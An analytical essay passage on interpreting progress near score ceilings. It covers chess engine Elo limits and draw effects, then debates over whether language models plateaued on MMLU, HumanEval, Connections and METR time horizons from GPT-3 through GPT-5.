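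Regan kept the estimate at 3500 to 3600 in his post *Truth From Zero?* (2017), written after Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the leading program Stockfish. He based it on the assumption that a slightly randomised version of a top program could score 10 to 15% against any strategy. A reader, Peter Gerdes, pointed out that perfect play does not necessarily earn the highest possible rating. Several moves may all preserve a draw, but a player who chose the ones that were hardest for an imperfect opponent to answer would win more often. Regan replied that his assumption already covered that strategy, and that a program scoring over 90% would refute it.

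Later work made the limit less certain. Regan's lecture notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), put it between 3500 and 4000, partly on the assumption that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent. Regan also warned that ratings inferred from the quality of moves become unreliable above about 3100. One straight-line fit to games from late 2024 put error-free play at only 3193.

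### What happened after the forecast

At the start of 2018, Felten put Stockfish's Elo rating at around 3400 and AlphaZero's at perhaps 3500. At 50 points a year, ratings could rise for only a couple more years before reaching the limit of 3600, and Felten expected growth to flatten within a few years.

Today's ratings do not directly show whether a program has passed the limit of 3600, because each list has its own starting point and pool of players. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs, rated the best one at 3792 in fast games in May 2026. In September, Banks (2026) reported in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that the top program on another CCRL list, for games with shuffled starting positions, had a rating of 4101. The forecast that ratings will level off is easier to check, by following successive versions of a program within one list.

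Stockfish gained 80 points on the Swedish list between version 10 (November 2018) and version 16 (June 2023), according to *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023). That is about 17 points a year on the same hardware, a third of the earlier pace, though the margins of error are 25 to 50 points. Sandin described the top of the list as "extremely congested".

Computer Chess Index (2026) compares Stockfish versions over a longer period, testing them at three speeds on one processor with one set of openings. Version 9 came out in February 2018, weeks after Felten's forecast, and version 18 in January 2026.

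| Time per player | Elo points a year, February 2018 to October 2021 | October 2021 to January 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, plus 0.08 per move | 98 | 25 | 59 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | 78 | 11 | 42 |
| 144 seconds, plus 1.12 per move | 56 | 14 | 34 |

The slowdown came about two years later than Felten's arithmetic implied, after a burst of faster progress. Much of that burst came from Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, which introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. It gained 90 to 168 Elo points, depending on the speed, over the version released less than eight months earlier.

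Over the eight years, the pace was above 50 points a year in the fastest games and well below that in the slowest. With more thinking time, both sides make fewer errors, so an improved program has fewer to exploit. The total gains, from 268 points to 470, exceed the 200 or so that Stockfish could still gain according to Felten's figures. But games this fast contain more errors, so these gains do not disprove a limit near 3600 in slow games.

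### How draws compress ratings

Chess is very probably a draw with perfect play, so two programs that rarely make mistakes will draw most of their games. CCRL's ten best programs drew 75 to 90% of their games, while programs rated around 2600 drew about a fifth to a third. Since a draw counts as half a point, frequent draws pull scores towards 50% and rating gaps towards zero.

Counting draws makes the difference between two chess engines look small, while leaving them out exaggerates it. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, a lead of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the odds are 9.5 to 1, equivalent to a lead of 391 points. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which is a lead of 100 points if draws are counted and an infinite lead if they are not.

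The share of draws caps the Elo lead one program can have over another. If two programs draw a fraction d of their games, the better one can average at most 1 − d/2 points per game, even if it never loses. The largest possible lead is 70 Elo points with 80% draws, 35 with 90%, and 7 with 98%. In the forum thread *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022), Larry Kaufman, a developer of the program Komodo, noted that the top five programs on a CCRL list were within four points of one another.

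Testers therefore often start games from unbalanced openings, positions that already give one side a clear advantage. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, so that neither benefits overall. The better program wins more often from the stronger side and draws more often from the weaker side. The engine championship TCEC chooses such openings for some of its leagues partly to keep draws below 80%.

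Pohl (2026) used openings of this kind in games with 30 minutes per player. White won 36.5% of the games, Black won 0.1%, and 63.4% were draws. Pohl calls the resulting ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because they have no realistic connection to human ratings.

The choice of conditions changes the measured progress considerably. Stockfish 16 came out in June 2023 and Stockfish 18 in January 2026, and different tests give these gains between them:

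| Test | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's own matches, two releases added together | up to 92 |
| Pohl, unbalanced openings, 30 minutes per player | 64 |
| Computer Chess Index, 144 seconds | 44 |
| Computer Chess Index, 8 seconds | 38 |
| Computer Chess Index, 60 seconds | 20 |

The developers' own figures show little levelling off. They reported gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026. These add up to at most 186 points in 4.4 years, or 42 a year, not far below the pace Felten expected to end.

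The same announcements also report results for pairs of games, and by that measure the gains between versions have shrunk. Version 16 won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost against its predecessor. For the next three versions, the ratios were up to 4.5, 4 and a little over 3. The Elo figures are maximums from matches against an earlier version of the same program, so they probably overstate the gain against other opponents. In Pohl's tests, which also pit Stockfish against itself but under fixed conditions, it gained about 30 Elo points a year from version 16 to version 19.

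## MMLU and the 2024 claim that language models had plateaued

The Elo formula has no maximum, but most tests of language models have a fixed top score. For several years the best known was MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with 14,079 of them set aside for testing models. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

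When MMLU came out, most language models scored close to the chance level of 25%. GPT-2 reached 32.4% after extra training on similar questions. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% with only a few worked examples in its prompt.

### Marcus's two tests

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used MMLU to argue, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, that progress had slowed. He was replying to Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, who had written that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus objected that the study Mollick cited had instead measured the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. That amount had halved about every eight months, which measures how quickly training was becoming more efficient, not how much the best models were improving.

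Marcus then plotted the MMLU accuracy of OpenAI's main models. Accuracy jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly rose from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, which came out 13 months later. Marcus called this tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

Marcus also raised the objection that a model scoring 85% cannot gain another 30 points, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. He thought that flaws in the test might put the practical ceiling at 95%. His gut feeling was that models had not yet reached it, but he looked for a second test where the problem would not arise.

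That test was Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups, each with a hidden link. Marcus guessed that bright people could get 90% or more. The programmer Lech Mazur had tested language models on 267 of the puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with 31.0 out of 100, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2. Marcus's chart of Mazur's data showed a big gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

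A change to log-odds could not have rescued progress on Connections, because below 50% that scale only makes a slowdown look worse.

### The readers' odds

One of Marcus's readers suggested converting the MMLU scores to odds. An accuracy of 54%, the reader's figure for GPT-3, gives odds of 1.17. GPT-4's 85% gives 5.7, and GPT-4 Turbo's 87% gives 6.7. The odds rose almost fivefold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only by a factor of 1.18 from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The reader added that a score of 93% would mean odds of 13.3, so a model at that level would be about twice as good as one at 87%. Another reader preferred to count halvings of the error rate, which is equivalent to using a log error scale.

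This answers other readers' complaint that a score of 85% cannot be doubled, but it does not remove the slowdown. The table below uses the reader's three scores and counts 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Its last row gives the reciprocal of the error rate, which favours late gains more than the other scales applied to ImageNet.

| Scale | Yearly gain, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Yearly gain, GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | Pace fell by a factor of |
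|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | 10.9 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Log-odds | 0.56 | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| Log error | 0.40 | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| Questions per mistake | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

In Mollick's terms, the odds doubled about every 15 months up to GPT-4, but at the later pace the next doubling would have taken four and a half years. The slowdown would be sharper if the calculation started from the 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for GPT-3 instead of the reader's 54%.

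A two-point gain is not strictly a plateau, so some scale could in principle turn it into steady progress. On that scale, each point between 85% and 87% would have to count, on average, for 5.9 times as much as a point between 54% and 85%. But it counts for only 1.6 times as much in log-odds and twice as much in log error.

If error is measured as the distance below a ceiling of 88.4%, log error changes at the same pace before and after GPT-4, but later models have scored well above that ceiling. With the 95% ceiling that Marcus suggested, the pace still falls by a factor of 2.4 after GPT-4.

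### How large a gain has to be

A score of 86% on a test of 14,079 questions has a standard error of 0.29 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.41 points, so a gain must exceed about 0.8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. In practice the threshold is somewhat lower because both models answer the same questions. It is about 0.5 points if exactly one model is right on a tenth of the questions.

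The reader's two-point gain passes that test, but the gain in OpenAI's own figures does not. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, and *simple-evals*, a table of its models' results, lists 86.7% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The difference is 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from no gain.

Differences in test conditions matter more than sampling error here. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models with prompts as uniform as possible. Most results came close to the developers' figures, but some differed by up to 5 points. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below the reported figure, which came from an internal version of the model. Google's Gemini Ultra had shown an even larger gap between methods, scoring 83.7% with an ordinary prompt and 90.04% with a more elaborate procedure.

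The comparison most favourable to progress takes GPT-4's score from Mai and Liang and GPT-4 Turbo's from OpenAI, a gain of 4.3 points. Even then, the yearly gain in log-odds falls from 0.49 to 0.31, although the yearly gain in questions per mistake rises from 1.2 to 1.7. This comparison is unfair because OpenAI let the model reason before answering, while Mai and Liang asked for the letter of the answer straight away. The evidence therefore supports a slowdown on MMLU over those 13 months, but not a precise estimate of its size.

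### Whether GPT-4 Turbo was the right model to plot

Another reader objected that GPT-4 Turbo was only a fast version of GPT-4. The reader argued that OpenAI's version numbers indicate the quality of the underlying model, so nobody should have expected a large improvement before GPT-5. On this view, Marcus's choice of models produced the flat stretch.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, it cut the price of input to a third of GPT-4's and the price of output to half, which an accuracy chart doesn't show. But the same announcement also called GPT-4 Turbo the next generation of GPT-4 and "more capable". Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page describes the April 2024 version as OpenAI's flagship at the time, so that version was a reasonable choice for a chart of OpenAI's best models.

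The record of other developers also counts against the objection that the flat stretch came only from OpenAI's decision to make a cheaper model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-4 held the top position for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If OpenAI's decision were the only cause, a competitor could have overtaken GPT-4 sooner.

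A long lead can also mean that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it arrived. Marcus compared the 13 months after a major release with a 34-month span that ended with one. He had no MMLU score for GPT-3.5, which was released during the longer span, so any flat stretches within that span would not have appeared on the chart. A fairer comparison would have covered a complete step from one generation to the next, which was impossible in April 2024.

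MMLU also did not capture some progress within the GPT-4 Turbo line. According to OpenAI, the model's MMLU score rose from 84.7% in the November 2023 version to 86.7% in the April 2024 version. Over the same period, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.3% to 73.4%. The gain on MATH was also larger in log-odds, 0.43 against 0.16, so the lack of room at the top of MMLU does not explain the whole difference.

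### What happened next

In November 2024, Marcus declared in *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. As new evidence, he cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that adding processors at the same rate no longer brought the same improvement, and an editor at *The Information*, a technology publication, who had reported that gains were slowing with OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model. Marcus stood by the April post but offered no new benchmark results.

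By then, the flat stretch on Connections had already ended. OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September. Mazur, in *nyt-connections*, reports scores on 436 original puzzles and on a harder version with up to four extra words that fit none of the groups:

| Model | Original puzzles | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.3 | |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 27.9 | 18.7 |
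| GPT-4.5 | | 34.2 |
| o1-preview | 87.1 | |
| o1 | 90.7 | 70.8 |
| o1-pro | | 82.5 |

Without long reasoning, OpenAI's models made no progress on the original puzzles between GPT-4 Turbo and the GPT-4o of November 2024. The plateau Marcus identified was therefore real, and it lasted for months after the April post. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a separate study of the game, found that the best model it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved only 18% of the puzzles, fewer than novice players did.

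The rise to o1-preview was steep on both scales, adding 59 points and multiplying the odds by 17, though odds are only a rough guide here because Mazur gives partial credit. Leaked solutions do not seem to explain the result. On the newest 100 puzzles in the harder version, o1 scored 70.2, almost the same as on the full set. In a simulation of the real game, which allows four mistakes, o1 solved 98.9% of puzzles, while the newspaper's players averaged about 71%.

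Marcus could reply that reasoning models are a different kind of progress. The November post defined scaling as adding data and computing power without fundamental changes in design, and predicted that this alone would bring less and less improvement. GPT-4.5, a larger model without long reasoning that OpenAI released in February 2025, gives some support to that narrower claim, since it scored less than half as much as o1 on the harder puzzles. But its odds of solving one were more than twice GPT-4o's. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports scores of 62.5% for GPT-4.5, 42.6% for o1 and 24.2% for the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models without long reasoning were therefore still improving substantially on some tests.

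Results over the following year contradicted the broader claim that language models as a whole had reached a plateau. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best OpenAI score rose from 49.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to 83.4% with o3 in April 2025. Using a different scale in April 2024 would not have helped predict this rise, because the earlier MMLU and Connections scores also showed a slowdown in log-odds. The claim was wrong because it assumed that the slowdown would continue.

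### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Marcus also showed a chart on which five to seven models from different developers had reached GPT-4's level, with none clearly ahead. Akhtar and colleagues measured this kind of clustering among top models in their study of 60 benchmarks. They treated the highest score so far as a test's maximum. They did not count reaching human level as saturation, because a test can still distinguish between models that score above that level.

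The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores on a leaderboard, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index falls from near 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error to near 0 when the gap is much larger. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with very high saturation.

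Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the index's trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

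The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index accounts for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. MMLU's 14,079 questions then count as about 119, and two scores near 86% have to be almost nine points apart to differ significantly. If the top and fifth models scored 87% and 85%, the index would be 0.82, which is classed as high saturation. With the full number of questions, it would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category.

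The index also cannot show why the top models score alike. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 even though the top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have stagnated, not that they have completed the task. They note that a new kind of model can make such a test informative again, as o1-preview did with Connections. The index does not measure change over time either. Five developers may reach the same score because progress has stopped or because the slower ones have caught up.

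Changing the scale cannot restore a test's ability to separate models, because it stretches a small gap and its standard error by nearly the same factor. The gap between 85% and 87% on MMLU is 4.8 standard errors whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. Adding questions would reduce the standard error, and using harder ones can widen the gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test with 2,500 questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was only 0.22.

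## GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5: two steps on several scales

Marcus's MMLU-based argument for a slowdown came back in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. In *New Scientist*, under the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", Alex Wilkins wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When the journalist Garrison Lovely asked which benchmarks, Wilkins named MMLU and HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 had added only a few points. On HumanEval, the scores from GPT-3 to GPT-5 were 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

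Lovely replied in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that both tests were too close to saturation for scores to rise by the same number of points again. That makes the two examples weak evidence for a slowdown, but it does not show that progress continued at the same pace.

Lovely also objected to how people compared models. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and the public noticed few releases in between. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, but by then developers were releasing new models almost monthly, and people compared GPT-5 with those. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* noted that GPT-5 did about as well on several coding tests as OpenAI's own o3, released four months earlier. Frequent releases make each advance look small even if the pace does not change, so comparing gains per month is fairer.

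Other critics made a narrower claim. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, argued that after GPT-4 companies gained less and less from making models larger, and turned to refining trained models for particular tasks. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) makes a similar point, quoting the computer scientist David Bader as saying that improvements were "slowing down". GPT-5 is a poor test of the claim about size. According to Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model at OpenAI, the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much computing power in initial training, and the step to GPT-5 did not. A smaller gain from a smaller increase in computing power is weak evidence about the returns to computing power, though it could still be a slowdown over time.

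### MMLU gains per month

OpenAI stopped adding new models to its public results in July 2025, a month before it released GPT-5. The best substitute for GPT-5 is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, 25 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI lists o3 at 93%. The table in this section uses that score, along with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 score comes from *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

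| Scale | Monthly gain, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Monthly gain, GPT-4 to o3 | Later pace as a share of the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | 1.25 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Log-odds | 0.062 | 0.030 | 48% |
| Log error | 0.042 | 0.027 | 64% |
| Questions per mistake | 0.16 | 0.28 | 169% |

Progress slowed after GPT-4 when measured in accuracy, log-odds or log error, so Wilkins's conclusion holds under the two usual corrections for saturation. It reverses only when progress is measured by the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of questions answered per mistake. That number rose from 1.8 for GPT-3 to 7.4 for GPT-4 and 14.3 for o3, so the second increase was larger.

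These figures ignore MMLU's chance level of 25% and any ceiling below 100%. Odds that account for both are the points a model scores above 25% divided by the points it falls short of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 94%, GPT-4 is 61.4 points above chance and 7.6 below the ceiling, so its odds are about 8 to 1. o3 is 68 points above chance and 1 point below the ceiling, so its odds are 68 to 1. Log error depends only on the distance to the ceiling.

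| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds a month, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Log-odds a month, GPT-4 to o3 | Log error a month, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Log error a month, GPT-4 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| 98% | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| 96% | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 95% | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| 94% | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.055 | 0.081 |
| 93.5% | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.057 | 0.106 |

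Correcting for chance by itself makes the slowdown look worse, because GPT-3's 43.9% was only 19 points better than guessing, which makes the climb to GPT-4 steeper. Lowering the ceiling has the opposite effect. In log-odds, progress is faster after GPT-4 than before it if the ceiling is below about 93.9%, and in log error if it is below about 95.6%. With a ceiling between those figures, progress slowed in log-odds but sped up in log error.

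This close to the ceiling, small differences in o3's score can also change the conclusion. OpenAI reports 92.8, 92.9 or 93.3%, depending on how long the model reasons before answering. With a score of 93.3% and a 94% ceiling, the gain in log-odds after GPT-4 is 0.100 a month, which turns the slowdown in the table into a speed-up. The difference between 93% and 93.3% is about 42 questions out of roughly 14,000. Depending on which of the three scores is used, the log-odds conclusion flips at a ceiling between 93.6% and 94.2%.

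The result also depends on the dates used. If GPT-5 scored no better than o3 and the calculation covers the full 29 months to its release, progress in log-odds sped up only if the ceiling is below about 93.6%.

### What the wrong answer keys imply

The best evidence on MMLU's ceiling comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Earlier critics had collected individual mistakes in the test, but Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of its 57 subjects, looking for the original source where they could. Weighting each subject by its size, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed.

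The flaws are of several types, and they do not all cost a good test-taker a point:

| Flaw | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct answer | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct answer among the options | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

A ceiling of 93.5% is too low because it assumes that a perfect test-taker fails every flawed question. They can often work out what an unclear question means, and when two options are correct they have a fair chance of picking the one in the key. If they lose points only on questions with a wrong key or no correct answer, the ceiling is about 98%. If they answer the sound questions correctly and guess at random on the flawed ones, it is 95.1%, because a quarter of the guesses match the key.

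Real models do match the answer key on flawed questions. In virology, the worst subject, the experts found only 43 of 100 questions sound, yet ten leading models scored between 55% and 60%. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised parts of the test during training. The law and logic results may have a simpler explanation, because most of the flawed questions in those subjects had more than one correct answer. But if memorisation played a part, a model could score above any ceiling based on what a knowledgeable person would answer.

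The estimate of 6.49% is uncertain. Professional law makes up 11% of MMLU, and 18 of the 100 law questions in the sample were flawed, so those 18 questions account for almost a third of the estimate. The standard error, calculated from the published counts, is about half a percentage point. The strictest ceiling could therefore be 93% or 94% as easily as 93.5%, and that difference is enough to change the answer in log-odds. The experts' judgement also adds uncertainty. When three of them checked the same questions in five subjects, they agreed almost completely on formal logic but much less on virology and human sexuality.

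A ceiling as low as 93.5% would also mean that o3 missed only about one sound question in 190 across 57 subjects, including professional law and college chemistry. That seems unlikely, because when Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from fifteen popular benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they found that leading models still failed some simple ones, such as primary-school word problems. Some of the MMLU answers for which o3 was marked wrong are probably real mistakes too.

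The most likely ceiling is therefore somewhat above 93.5%. If so, progress on MMLU slowed after GPT-4 when measured in log-odds. Whether it slowed in log error is unclear, because the threshold of 95.6% is in the middle of the plausible range for the ceiling.

### HumanEval and the score of zero

Wilkins's other example, HumanEval, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). It consists of 164 hand-written problems, each describing a small Python function for the model to write. Each problem has an average of 7.7 automatic checks, and an answer counts only if it passes all of them.

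GPT-3's score of zero has no finite log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. On this scale, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be infinitely larger than any later gain. The score may also not be exactly zero. Chen and colleagues give 0% for GPT-3 in their summary, but the model that solved nothing in their chart had 12 billion parameters, while the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. Elsewhere they put the GPT models at "near 0%".

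An analyst can get a finite figure by crediting GPT-3 with one solved problem. Log-odds then rise by 0.17 a month from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 0.067 a month from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The two rates would be equal only if GPT-3 had solved about 17% of the problems, so the exact replacement for zero hardly matters.

Log error is defined at a score of zero, and it gives the opposite result. The error rate fell from 100% to 33% between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a factor of three, and from 33% to 6.6% between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a factor of five. The monthly gain on this scale rose from 0.033 to 0.055. So on one of the two tests Wilkins chose, progress slowed in points and log-odds but sped up in log error, without any assumption about a ceiling.

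This reversal depends on GPT-4's score, however. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found reported scores between 67%, OpenAI's figure, and 82%. At 82%, the gain in log error falls from 0.050 a month from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to 0.035 a month from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so progress slows in log error as well as in points and log-odds. The reversal disappears if GPT-4's score is above about 77%. With added methods for planning and checking its answers, GPT-4 reached as much as 94.4%, higher than Wilkins's figure for GPT-5.

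The result depends just as much on which model is used as the end point. OpenAI's small model o4-mini solved 99.3% of the problems in April 2025 at its highest reasoning setting, while the larger o3 solved only 87 to 88%. GPT-5 and o4-mini differ by only about ten problems, but using o4-mini as the end point raises the later gain in log-odds to 0.17 a month, the same as the earlier gain when GPT-3 is credited with one problem.

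GPT-3's zero also had a particular cause, since OpenAI had not trained the model specifically to write code. Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems in July 2021. Part of the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 therefore came from adding a kind of training that GPT-3 lacked. Measured from Codex, the gains are much closer:

| Scale | Monthly gain, Codex to GPT-4 | Monthly gain, GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
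|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Log-odds | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| Log error | 0.038 | 0.055 |

### Time horizons

Lovely thought that time horizons allowed a cleaner comparison. METR had estimated that GPT-3 could complete software tasks that take people nine seconds, with a 50% chance of success. The figure was about five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculated that the horizon grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. (Lovely's percentages imply factors of about 33 and 27, because Lovely rounded GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes down to five.)

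| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |
| Growth factor | 36 | 25 |
| Months per doubling | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gain in minutes | 5 | 132 |
| Gain in minutes a month | 0.15 | 4.5 |

Lovely conceded that the smaller factor suggested "a relative slowdown", but pointed out that GPT-5 had also taken five months less than GPT-4. At the earlier monthly rate, the horizon would have grown 21-fold in the 29 months to GPT-5; it actually grew 25-fold. The same three estimates therefore show a smaller second step when compared by growth factor, a slightly faster pace when compared by growth factor per month, and a pace about 30 times the earlier one when compared by minutes added per month.

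The slight increase in the monthly rate is well within the margin of error. METR's 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. The safest reading is that the growth rate did not change noticeably. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", according to Transformer. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford similarly called the model an incremental step on benchmarks, but one that fitted the trend of fast progress.

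The result also doesn't depend on which model OpenAI called GPT-5. Lovely suggested that the company could have given o3 that name. METR put o3's time horizon at 94 minutes, 17 times GPT-4's, so the step would have looked much smaller. But o3 came out only 25 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled every 6.1 months, almost exactly the same rate as from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The choice of tasks affects the comparison more than the choice of name. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170 and different software for running the tests. GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes. METR did not retest GPT-3, which would have required significant changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. Using the old estimate of nine seconds for GPT-3, the horizon grew by a factor of 23 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 61 from GPT-4 to GPT-5,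 so the second step is now much larger. The horizon doubled every 7.5 months during the first step and every 4.9 months during the second.

That comparison mixes old and new tasks, and the old figure for GPT-3 may be too high for the new set. If retesting had lowered it by 35%, as it did GPT-4's, the earlier factor would still be 36, well below the later factor of 61. This reversal comes from changing the tasks, not the scale. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are no longer its latest.

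Lovely also made the comparison starting from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Many people's sense of a great leap came from switching from that model to GPT-4. The time horizon rose ninefold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes, much less than the 25-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%, GPT-4 gained 19 points, and GPT-5 gained another 26. On MMLU, however, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, and the 16-point gain to GPT-4 was larger than the later gain to o3, in log-odds as well as in points. Lovely's view that GPT-5 was the bigger step up is therefore right for two of the three measures.

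### Comparing tests that were hard at the time

Epoch AI tried to avoid saturation by using different tests for the two steps. For each step, it looked for benchmarks that researchers cited widely in those years and that the earlier model had struggled with. It could then measure the step to GPT-5 on difficult science and mathematics questions instead of on MMLU, where scores had little room left to rise. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements in both steps.

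Epoch AI could not find results for the original GPT-4 on three of the later tests, so it used the earliest version of GPT-4 with a score. On two tests that was a minor update from June 2023, but on a set of competition mathematics problems it was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a considerably better model. Epoch AI therefore describes the resulting gains as a loose lower bound on the full gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

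Lovely's coding examples illustrate such a comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in existing software, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of tasks in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65%. That 62-point gain took about 21 months, while GPT-4's 67-point gain over GPT-3 on HumanEval took 34. By this measure, progress in coding sped up from 2 points a month to 3.

A point on SWE-bench Verified may not represent the same amount of progress as a point on HumanEval. Comparing gains on two different tests avoids the assumption that a point near the top of a single test is worth as much as a point in the middle, but it assumes instead that points on different tests are equal, which is no easier to defend.

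Epoch AI acknowledges that its choice of tests was subjective and that raw percentage points are an imperfect measure, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Both gains are five percentage points, but the first is 3.7 times as large as the second in log-odds and 6.6 times as large in log error.

Selecting tests that the earlier model did poorly on also favours large gains. Such tests always leave room to improve, and researchers are more likely to keep citing a hard test once newer models start to improve on it, so a test on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored close to zero would have been less likely to make the list. The method can show that the models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 mastered problems that GPT-4 could not solve, but it would tend to produce large gains in both periods even if one step had been considerably smaller than the other.

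## GPQA Diamond: one series read as exponential, slowing and steady

GPQA was one of the tests that replaced MMLU as models approached MMLU's maximum score. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, even with an average of more than 30 minutes of web access. Experts who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%.

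GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the GPQA benchmark. It has 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts tested got wrong. An example question on the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page is which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states with given lifetimes. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and random guessing would get about 25%.

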